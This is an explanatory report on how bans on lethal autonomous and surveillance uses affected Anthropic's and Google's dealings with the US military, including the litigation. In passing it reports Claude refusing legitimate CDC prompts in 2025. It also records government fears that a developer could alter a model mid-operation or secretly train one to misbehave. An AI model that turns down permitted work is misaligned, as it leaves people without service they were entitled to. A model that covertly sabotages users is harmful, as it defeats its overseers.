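# How limits on military and lethal use affect the competitive position of AI developers

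## What a usage restriction is and how it can help or hurt the developer that sets one

A usage restriction is a rule, in a contract or policy, that forbids customers from using a developer's AI model in certain ways. Some developers, for example, forbid armed forces from using their models to attack people without a human decision. Some governments refuse to buy on those terms. The disagreement is partly moral, about who is responsible for a killing, and partly commercial, because a developer that refuses the work may lose it to a rival.

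The best-documented case is the dispute between Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, and the US Department of War (the Department of Defense's name for itself since September 2025). Anthropic's terms for the Department "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Department wanted an "any lawful use" term instead, which would let it use the models for anything the law permits. Anthropic refused, and the Department excluded it from military procurement. They were still in litigation on 18 November 2026, when the government opposed a rehearing by the full appeals court in Washington, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

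### What the clause stops

The ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" is narrower than the phrase might suggest. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), applied it to weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". He said Claude already did intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations for the Department, and he called the partially autonomous weapons now used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy. His main objection to full autonomy was that current models are too unreliable for it. Fortune (2026) reported that the company is "not categorically against fully autonomous weapons".

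Ordinary customers get much stricter terms. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, they may not build or operate software for targeting or fire control, put weapons on drones, or use Claude for battlefield management. Anthropic reserves the right to loosen these rules for governments, based on criteria that include the agency's legal authorities, the safeguards against mistakes and the degree of democratic oversight. The only example in *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) allows foreign intelligence analysis but keeps the ban on designing or using weapons. The Department of War got broader terms, which by January 2026 also permitted offensive cyber operations. In the negotiations, Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept two.

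Amodei estimated in a CBS interview, cited by PPC Land, that Anthropic already supported about 98 to 99 percent of potential military applications. He is an interested party, and his estimate counts kinds of use, not money. It is still plausible that Anthropic supported most applications, because language models read, summarise, draft and plan, and most of an army's text work, from supply schedules to intelligence reports, is far removed from firing weapons. A narrow ban on autonomous attack therefore leaves most military sales open, provided the buyer will accept any ban.

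A limit on lethal autonomy can still allow AI to recommend targets. Brianna Rosen points out in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that decision support and target generation fall below the threshold of lethal autonomy but still contribute to strikes, and that militaries already use AI this way in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. A model that ranks a hundred buildings for bombing stays within Anthropic's two limits as long as an officer makes the selection, even if the officer reviews the ranking only briefly.

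### Degrees of human involvement in an attack

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in effect since 25 January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The table compares that definition with Anthropic's military clause, as Amodei explained it.

| What the system does | Who selects the target | Status under Directive 3000.09 | Status under Anthropic's clause |
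|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics, planning, intelligence analysis | No one; there is no attack | Outside the directive | Open |
| Recommends targets | A human, from the system's suggestions | Outside it, or semi-autonomous if built into a weapon | Open |
| Homes in on a target after launch | A human, before launch | Semi-autonomous weapon | Open |
| Selects and attacks while an operator can intervene | The system | Autonomous weapon, "operator-supervised" | Unclear |
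| Selects and attacks with no operator able to intervene | The system | Autonomous weapon | Barred |

The fourth row matters commercially. The Department counts a weapon as autonomous even when an operator can override it, whereas Amodei wrote of weapons that remove humans entirely. A gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor supervises is autonomous by the Department's definition but arguably not in Amodei's sense. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a general failure to agree on what the term means. An unclear boundary is itself a problem for a buyer, because a commander cannot tell in advance which uses the supplier will dispute.

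Practice may also be shifting toward the lower rows of the table. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine to envisage "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", rather than systems where a human initiates them, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the Department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

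The directive requires the Department to design autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve each attack. The Department never defined "appropriate levels", an omission the Arms Control Association noted in the 2023 text. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the wording as a missed chance to clear up an ambiguity dating from 2012.

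Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. Among other things, the officials check that the weapon can keep an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, and that it will break off or ask the operator if it cannot. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against equipment such as incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. Rosen notes that the directive is internal policy, not a statute, and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic adds that it does not bind the CIA. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's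 Spanish-language version of the Bloomberg report.

An "any lawful use" term therefore covers autonomous weapons that have passed review. Anthropic's clause excludes weapons that the US government allows itself to build, so the two terms conflict, even though the clause prohibits only a narrow range of uses.

### Where a limit can sit, and who can enforce it

A developer can write a limit into a contract, train it into the model, or build it into the way the model runs.

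Contractual limits are the easiest kind to write but the hardest to enforce. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's clause was a "purely contractual limit" and that the company had no technical means of enforcing it and no direct view of how the Department used Claude. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but the monitor cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot read the scores. A developer can terminate the contract or sue once it learns of a breach, but it depends largely on the customer to learn of one. This weakens Amodei's argument for the clause, reported by Fortune, that he knew of no user who had run up against the company's limits. A developer that cannot see the prompts would hear of a clash only if the customer raised it.

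A developer can also train the model itself to decline prohibited requests, wherever it runs and whether or not anyone is monitoring it. But a refusal depends on what the model can infer from the prompt, and a request to rank a list of coordinates may look the same in an exercise and in a war. Models can also refuse legitimate requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude turned down some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The developer largely loses control over a trained limit once it delivers the model, since Anthropic cannot alter a model already running on the Department's systems and must train a new one to replace it.

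Military buyers have reason to fear a limit most when the model itself enforces it, because they see it as a possible point of failure. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Department told the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, that lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate during operations, and that the judges found the concern reasonable.

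A developer that offers its model only through the cloud can keep enforcing its limits after the customer starts using it. OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, agreed to a cloud-only service with the Department of War in February 2026. OpenAI reports in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it keeps control of its safety stack, which is the training, classifiers and monitoring a developer uses to block or detect forbidden use. It also reports that the agreement rules out edge deployment, which means running the model on the device itself, such as a drone. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need edge deployment, and that running its own classifiers lets it verify independently that the customer respects its limits.

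The first argument is strong for a drone that loses its radio link but weaker for a weapon that stays connected, because a model in a data centre could in principle send it targets. The remaining protections in that case are the classifiers, OpenAI's own staff and the contract. The contractual ban applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and Directive 3000.09, whose standard is undefined, requires rather little. Outsiders cannot test OpenAI's claims because the full contract is not public.

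### How a restriction changes the developer's position

The most direct loss for a developer that restricts use is the contract itself. Anthropic held a two-year agreement with the Department worth up to $200 million. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every Department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term. After that, the breadth of a restriction hardly mattered, because a single exception was enough to break the term. How much the buyer loses by walking away depends on whether it has a substitute supplier, meaning a developer that can provide a comparable model without the disputed restriction. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from, but the government allowed six months to phase out Claude, which suggests that switching would cause some disruption.

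Developers also earn revenue from contractors that build their models into the contractors' own products. These contractors follow their customers' rules and sometimes also act on their customers' attitudes toward a developer. One Anthropic partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

Government penalties can go much further than a refusal to buy. In this case, the Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which allows the government to exclude a supplier's products from specified systems and contracts. The Department used two statutes, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, of which only the first refers to "an adversary". As a litigant in the California court, Anthropic forecast that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars",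 at least ten times the ceiling of the lost agreement. The D.C. Circuit wrote in April of a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Customers and employees may respond well or badly to a restriction. More than a hundred business customers wrote to Anthropic in alarm after the government acted. But a company can also win buyers who like a supplier that keeps to its stated limits, and keep staff who joined because of those limits. Anthropic told the court that giving up the two limits would "contradict our deeply held values", and 38 people who work at major AI companies warned in a brief that the penalties would chill professional debate. The brief shows that some of the people AI companies compete to hire sympathize with Anthropic, but it isn't evidence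 that anyone changed jobs.

The slowest effect of a restriction comes through later rules. A restriction puts a developer at a disadvantage only while its competitors are free of it, so the disadvantage ends if the limit becomes law for all of them. Amodei has said that Congress must ultimately set the guardrails, and OpenAI asked the Department to offer its terms to every AI company. Penalties, however, can hurt a developer that sets limits. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes seventeen former officials, who warned in October 2026 that no developer can promise safe products "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation".

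### The comparison that the question needs

A restriction hurt a developer if the developer would have done better in the same market without it. Nobody can observe how it would have done. In a fast-growing industry, comparing the developer before and after it lost a contract over the restriction can make a harmful restriction look helpful. For example, a hypothetical developer earns $10 billion in the year before it loses the contract and $30 billion in the year after. If it would have earned $33 billion without the restriction, the restriction cost it $3 billion in revenue that year, even though its revenue tripled.

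Another problem with Anthropic's case is that the buyer's policy changed while the restriction stayed the same. The restriction had been in force for two years, during which the Department granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance and signed the $200 million agreement. A before-and-after comparison would therefore measure how Hegseth's order affected a developer with a restriction. That is useful, but it would not show much about how much the same clause hurts a developer under a more tolerant government.

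Comparing Anthropic with a rival does not isolate the effect of usage restrictions either. OpenAI claims the same two limits as Anthropic plus a third, and it got a contract. The different outcomes could come from the wording, OpenAI's acceptance of "all lawful purposes", its cloud-only design, or Anthropic's public quarrel with the government at the time.

The courts disagree about the effect of that quarrel. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded in August 2026 that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and had not proved that it would have taken the same measures over the company's contracting position alone. The D.C. Circuit had already written in April that Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses was the impetus for the designation under Section 4713, in an order reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).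 In September it found "no causal connection" between the company's speech and that designation, which it attributed to the failed negotiations, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). If the California court is right, Anthropic would probably have lost the contract but avoided the designation if it had kept its clause and stayed quiet, so most of the damage came from the quarrel. If the D.C. Circuit is right, the designation is among the harms caused by the clause. The California finding rests partly on who bore the burden of proof, so it is weaker as evidence of what caused the measures than as a legal ruling.

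A comparison with an imaginary developer that has no restriction must also specify whether it never set one or dropped it later, and when. If Anthropic had never set the limit, it would have had nothing to refuse in 2026. If it had given way on 27 February, the last day of the ultimatum, it might have fared little better than it did. The California court read a government filing as conceding that acceptance that day would not have averted the penalties, because officials feared that the company might secretly alter its model whatever the contract allowed.

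## Google, 2018 to 2026: leaving Project Maven and returning to military work

Google ruled out weapons work in 2018 and lifted the ban in 2025. Its record therefore allows a comparison of its dealings with the US government with and without a restriction, over a much longer period than Anthropic's dispute. The comparison is rough because both AI and the government's attitude to its suppliers changed in the meantime.

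### What Google supplied to Project Maven

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to widen its use of AI on surveillance imagery. It wanted software that could detect, tag and track objects or people in pictures and video from aircraft and satellites, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025).

Google worked on the image recognition. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes an internal timeline that described the core technology as "detection, classification, and (limited) tracking of certain classes of objects". The software would find an object in a frame of drone video, label it, and follow it through later frames. In October 2017, a Google team met the intended users, Air Force data analysts, at Beale Air Force Base, a hub for drone pilots. The analysts were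 due to start testing the software in June 2018.

This kind of software labels what appears in camera footage, and people decide whether to attack, so Anthropic's two limits of 2026 would have allowed it. Many Google employees objected anyway, because better image analysis could improve the targeting of drone strikes.

Google got the work through a Virginia contractor, ECS Federal, on terms that barred either side from issuing a press release without the other's consent. After the news broke in March 2018, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the contract was "only" for $9 million. But emails from the previous September show that Aileen Black of Google's defence sales team put the total deal at $25 to $30 million, of which Google would receive $15 million over 18 months. She added, "As the program grows expect spend is budgeted at 250 M per year."

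The Intercept took the $250 million figure as Google's expected revenue, but Black's word "spend" could equally mean the Pentagon's budget for the whole programme, which Google would have shared with other suppliers. Amazon had competed for the contract, and its cloud business already ran some Maven workloads. The reliable figure is $15 million over 18 months, or about $10 million a year. The $250 million is better read as the most Google could have hoped for.

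Black saw benefits beyond the fee. The Pentagon was "really fast tracking" Google's cloud security certification, which she called "priceless". She also described Maven as directly related to the Pentagon's plans to move its computing to the cloud.

### The 2018 revolt and the AI Principles

Fei-Fei Li, then the chief scientist at Google Cloud, had warned in the same email chain that journalists would seize on any suggestion that Google was secretly building AI weapons.

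By April 2018, more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to CNAS's *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*. The count later passed 4,000, and about a dozen people resigned. The signatories began by saying that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked Google to cancel Maven and to promise that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology, as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018).

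The signatories also answered the objection that rivals would do the work anyway. They wrote that the participation of Microsoft and Amazon did not make the project "any less risky for Google", and that Google's motto and direct reach into billions of lives set it apart (Common Dreams, 2018). This argument was partly commercial, since a company that depends on the trust of ordinary users may lose more from military work than one that sells mainly to businesses.

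On 1 June 2018 Google announced that it would let the contract expire in March 2019, which The Intercept (2019) called a major concession to Google's workers. Google then published a set of AI Principles with a section titled "Applications we will not pursue". *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) quotes the section as excluding weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". The section also excluded surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

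Google promised much less than the letter had demanded. Its principles ruled out certain products but left the company free to sell to armed forces. They might even have allowed Maven, since one could argue that the principal purpose of image recognition is to identify things. The principles also bound only Google, guiding which projects it took on, whereas Anthropic's clause restricted what a customer could do with a product it had already bought.

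Later in 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a Pentagon cloud contract worth $10 billion over ten years. According to Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*, a spokesperson said Google withdrew because it could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles and because parts of the contract required government certifications it lacked. The Pentagon also wanted a single vendor, and Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract* reports that Google said it would have bid for parts of the work if several companies could have shared it.

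The missing certifications made Google a weak candidate for the whole contract, so its principles may not have been the main reason it didn't bid. Leaving Maven could have contributed, because the project had sped up certification, but this is a guess. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021 and divided its replacement among four companies, including Google, in 2022, so the $10 billion is a poor measure of what Google gave up.

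### Maven after Google

The Pentagon kept expanding Maven, allocating another $100 million to it one month after news of Google's contract broke. It withheld its Maven records, so it is hard to trace who took over Google's share of the work in 2019. An official argued in a December 2018 memo, published by The Intercept (2019), that the project was too sensitive for any records to be released. Maven never depended on Google alone, because ECS Federal held the main contract throughout and Amazon was already involved.

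Google's best-documented successor on Project Maven is Palantir, a US data-analytics company. Palantir built prototypes of what became the Maven Smart System, and in May 2024 it won a five-year production contract with a ceiling of $480 million. In May 2025 the Pentagon added $795 million (Maher, 2025, *Pentagon surges Palantir Maven Smart System contract spending to more than $1B*), raising the ceiling to $1.275 billion through May 2029. By May 2025 the system had more than 20,000 active users, more than double the number in January.

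A ceiling is the most the Pentagon may order under a contract. An Army official told DefenseScoop that the ceiling was raised in anticipation of future demand and that "no acquisition decisions have been made". HigherGov's contract record, *W911QX24D0012*, shows that the government had committed $328.9 million, about a quarter of the ceiling, by September 2025.

Google could probably have won only a small part of this money. Palantir sells licences for what Defense Daily's *Amid Soaring Demand, Palantir Gets $795 Million Boost For Maven Smart System* calls a "battlespace awareness software platform", which commanders use to direct operations. Google supplied image recognition, which is one input to such a platform. To win more, Google would have had to build a different product and then displace a company whose prototypes had led to a contract without competition, for which HigherGov lists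 a single bid.

A rough low estimate of the revenue Google gave up is $70 million by March 2026, assuming it would have kept earning about $10 million a year after March 2019. A high estimate is about $250 million a year, based on the government's commitments to Palantir in the first 16 months. This matches the figure in Black's email, but Google would have needed the entire contract to earn that much. The true loss was probably much closer to the low estimate, perhaps plus some lost income from cloud hosting.

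### The end of the weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, co-wrote the post announcing the change. He cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the decision.

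Hassabis later told staff that the principles had not changed, and that Google needed to work with governments so democratic values would prevail. Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from DeepMind in 2026, disputes both claims. He points out that the old text named things Google would not do, while the new test is apparently whether benefits "substantially outweigh" harms. He also argues that, even if democracies must stay ahead in military AI, Google could supply AI for uses it finds acceptable and refuse the rest.

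Turner is a critic with a personal stake, but the change he describes matters to buyers as well as employees. Anyone can check a proposed project against a list of banned uses, whereas a test that weighs benefits against harms gives managers far more room to approve a contract and makes it much harder for outsiders to hold them accountable.

### Gemini and the classified agreement

Google was soon a major military supplier of AI. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with several companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. That December it launched GenAI.mil, a platform for its personnel built on Google's Gemini models. Constantin (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* that the platform grew from 80,000 users at launch to 1.5 million daily users by June 2026. The daily figure is doubtful, because the Department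 of War reported in May that 1.3 million people had used the platform at any time since its launch. The 1.5 million may also be a running total, but even then a large part of the Pentagon's workforce had used Gemini.

Google still turned down some military work. It submitted a successful proposal to a $100 million Pentagon prize contest for technology to control autonomous drone swarms by voice. On 11 February 2026 it dropped out after an internal ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). The official explanation was a lack of resources, according to The Next Web.

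In March 2026 the New York Times reported, in a passage that Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped the Project Maven contract in 2018. Some feared that it might "bow out again". A court brief supporting Anthropic, signed by several Google researchers, added to the concern. These accounts come from anonymous sources, but they are the most direct evidence that the 2018 decision damaged Google's standing with the Pentagon.

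Despite the distrust, Google agreed in late April 2026 to let the Department use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". A Google spokesperson called the agreement an amendment to an existing contract. The contract states that Gemini "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control". But it also denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making" and requires the company to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request.

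This wording comes from a report in The Information that relied on one person familiar with the deal. Reuters said in an article in The Jerusalem Post that it could not verify the report. A source confirmed the "all lawful use" term to Axios (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). On 1 May the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* listed Google among eight companies cleared to deploy AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". In a letter to Hegseth in July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that Congress still had no details of the contracts beyond that phrase.

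If the reported wording is accurate, Google kept very little control. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told The Information that "should not be used for" is only a wish and that ignoring it would not breach the contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, added that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to intervene between identifying a target and firing on it (both quoted in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*). Technical limits add little protection, since Google has to help adjust them when asked. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Bullock says the company would have to remove any safeguard that blocked a lawful use.

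### Why the employees lost in 2026

On the day Google signed, more than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to reject classified work. They argued that the company could not know what its models were doing on classified networks, so refusing was the only way to avoid contributing to serious harm. The letter later gathered about a thousand signatures, according to a DeepMind researcher.

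Turner had tried a different approach, reasoning that Google would not care about losing a hundred ordinary engineers but might care about losing a few people it could hardly replace. He lobbied Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, and wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and a review body, which would still have allowed uses such as missile defence. Hassabis sent him to senior policy staff, who never evaluated the proposal. Turner resigned in June. Dean left by August, though Turner says nothing public connects Dean's departure to the deal.

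More people have resigned since. René Mayrhofer, a Google security leader, wrote that as a pacifist he would not work for militaries engaged in offensive warfare (eWeek, *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’*). In October 2026 the researchers Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch told the BBC they had left over Google's AI deals with the US military (Financial Express, *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*). Kirsch considers current models "not robust enough" for military use and Google's oversight inadequate. Google answered that it reviews every public-sector contract under a consistent process. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* notes that the reporting does not establish that Google's models select targets on their own.

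Employees had less leverage than in 2018. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened tech workers, and that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the first revolt. Some staff did not know about the deal.

Refusing had also become riskier. In 2018 Google could give in to its staff by letting a contract worth about $10 million a year expire. By April 2026 OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, and the government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing. A Google manager who wanted to refuse would have had to justify a risk to the whole company. That risk probably mattered more than the smaller number of signatures, though nobody outside Google's leadership can say how it weighed the two.

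### Whether abstention cost Google access or changed what the military got

Google kept its long-term access to military work. It won a share of the Pentagon's cloud business in 2022, while its weapons pledge was still in force, and by 2025 its models powered the Pentagon's main AI platform. The lasting effect was a reputation for unreliability, which worried some officials in 2026 but did not stop them from signing with the company.

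The Department seems to have tolerated a supplier that declined particular projects much better than one that limited how the Department could use a product it had bought. Google left the drone-swarm contest in February 2026 and got its classified agreement in April. Anthropic, which was already working on classified systems, was excluded over two contractual limits. Google might also have been excluded if it had insisted on a binding version of its old pledge after Hegseth's January 2026 order, so its recovery is weak evidence that a developer can keep a usage restriction in its contracts and still sell to this government.

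Leaving Project Maven changed Google's own work more than it changed what the military obtained. Maven continued without Google and grew into a system with tens of thousands of users. Google's departure may have delayed the image recognition or made it worse for a time, but the project's secrecy makes that impossible to judge. Employees wrote in 2018 that other firms' participation did not excuse Google. That was a claim about Google's responsibility, and Maven's growth does not refute it. But one company's withdrawal was unlikely to keep AI out of drone warfare while the Pentagon had other suppliers.

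## Anthropic and the US Department of War: the refusal, the exclusion and the court rulings

Unlike Google in 2018, Anthropic wanted to keep supplying the armed forces while prohibiting two uses of Claude. The public record of the dispute is unusually full because the government had to file its internal documents with the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, where Judge Rita Lin heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. Lin set out the events in her order of 27 August 2026, and the two sides dispute little of her account.

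### The negotiation over "all lawful uses"

US agencies had used Claude since November 2024 through Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, according to *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, a copy of an earlier order in the case. The Department's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a security clearance, and in July 2025 the Department's AI office awarded Anthropic the agreement worth up to $200 million. Lin found that the Department had identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2026.

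In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on the Department's GenAI.mil platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and make Claude available to the Department, its contractors and their subcontractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to lift its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. From 4 December to 4 March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract wording. Lin called the private negotiations respectful.

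In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" term, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". After that, Michael could hardly have granted Anthropic an exception without contradicting his superior's written policy, though he continued to exchange drafts. On 15 January, Amodei sent Michael a detailed explanation of the limits. Amodei wrote that they came from the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Anthropic was not second-guessing how the Department ran its operations.

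Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published an essay in January that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying the Department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

### The ultimatum and the directives of 27 February

Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth on 24 February. By Heck's account, which Lin treated as undisputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or open to tampering. But he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Department, the Department's partners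 or any other agency.

Hegseth also mentioned the alternative of using the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the military should not force a company to supply a product that endangers military systems.

In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Department the access it wanted. He accepted that the Department makes military decisions, and said the company had never objected to a particular operation.

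President Trump posted an order on Truth Social, his social media platform, at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline passed. It told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the transition.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He accused the company of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He also announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban would have stopped an aircraft maker that supplies the military from using Claude to answer emails from airlines.

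Agencies with no military role obeyed within days. The Treasury, the Federal Housing Finance Agency and the Office of Personnel Management, which manages federal staff, stopped using Claude.

### The designations of 3 March

The Department prepared its formal justification after Hegseth announced the decision. On Monday 2 March, one business day after the posts, Michael wrote a four-page memo that Lin described as the government's entire rationale. Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March.

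One designation rests on Section 3252, which lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from procurements for national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command or weapons. The other rests on Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to the National Law Review, Hegseth found under Section 4713 that removing Claude was "necessary to protect national security" and that an "urgent national security interest" required immediate action. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted that the Department applied its designation to all of Anthropic's affiliates, products and services.

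Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit in a brief that it received notice of the Section 4713 designation on 4 March but did not receive the determination itself until 19 March. It filed its two lawsuits on 9 March, so it had to sue before seeing the determination.

Negotiations continued for a day after the designations. On the morning of 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach an agreement. On 5 March the Department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and extended the prohibition to contracts with defence companies.

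### What the Department feared

The Department's main argument was that the government, rather than a software company, should decide how to fight. Voters can hold a government responsible for a war, but they have no such power over a company. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objected to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

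This argument has some merit even when the veto is narrow. Armed forces that have built their planning around one model cannot replace it during an operation, so its supplier can have more power in practice than it has under the contract.

Michael supported the charge with two incidents. He declared that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the Department it would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of the limits. In his memo he called this a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

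Anthropic offered to relax its rule in some cases, which was a concession compared with a flat ban. But granting exceptions by telephone would have left the company with a decision to make while an operation was under way. The Department had reason to dislike that, and a fixed ban might have worried it less, so Anthropic probably hurt its own case by trying to be flexible.

In the other incident, an unnamed Anthropic executive made a remark to a company that supplies software for the Department's operations. According to Michael, the executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation, even though the contract clearly permitted it. The record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the work or objected on legal or moral grounds. Michael named no step that Anthropic took to stop the use, and Amodei told the Department before the penalties that the company had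 no objection. The remark is weak evidence of a threat, though a military official who heard about it second-hand might well have been alarmed.

Government lawyers also cited the prompts that Claude had refused at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Nothing in the record suggests that the agency suspected malice or even negligence. The refusals are a reason to fear that a model will sometimes turn down legitimate work, but not a reason to fear sabotage.

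The Department's account of the technical danger changed during the litigation. In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and he repeated the warning in a declaration of 17 March. Anthropic then gave evidence that it could do neither after delivering a model. A week later, Michael discussed only the risk from new versions, and government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the Department's "true concern".

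That left the possibility of Anthropic secretly training a future model to misbehave. Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit took this seriously at the hearing on 19 May. He said it hardly mattered whether the court considered the current model or the one the Department would need in three months, which would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

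The concern is reasonable, because testing cannot reveal everything a large model might do. But it applies to every developer, and Lin noted that the government had conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic differed from other developers in that the Department said it no longer trusted the company.

### What Anthropic answered

Amodei told the Department that his doubts about Claude's reliability in autonomous weapons came from Anthropic's own training and testing. His main objection to mass surveillance was that AI makes possible a degree of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also argued that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended.

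Anthropic insisted on both limits, so the penalty cannot be attributed to the lethal one alone. The Department demanded that the company drop both, and Lin mentions no offer to accept one without the other. The Department might have been more willing to tolerate a developer that barred only autonomous weapons, since that limit rests on a technical judgement that better models could change. But it might equally have punished any exception to Hegseth's memorandum.

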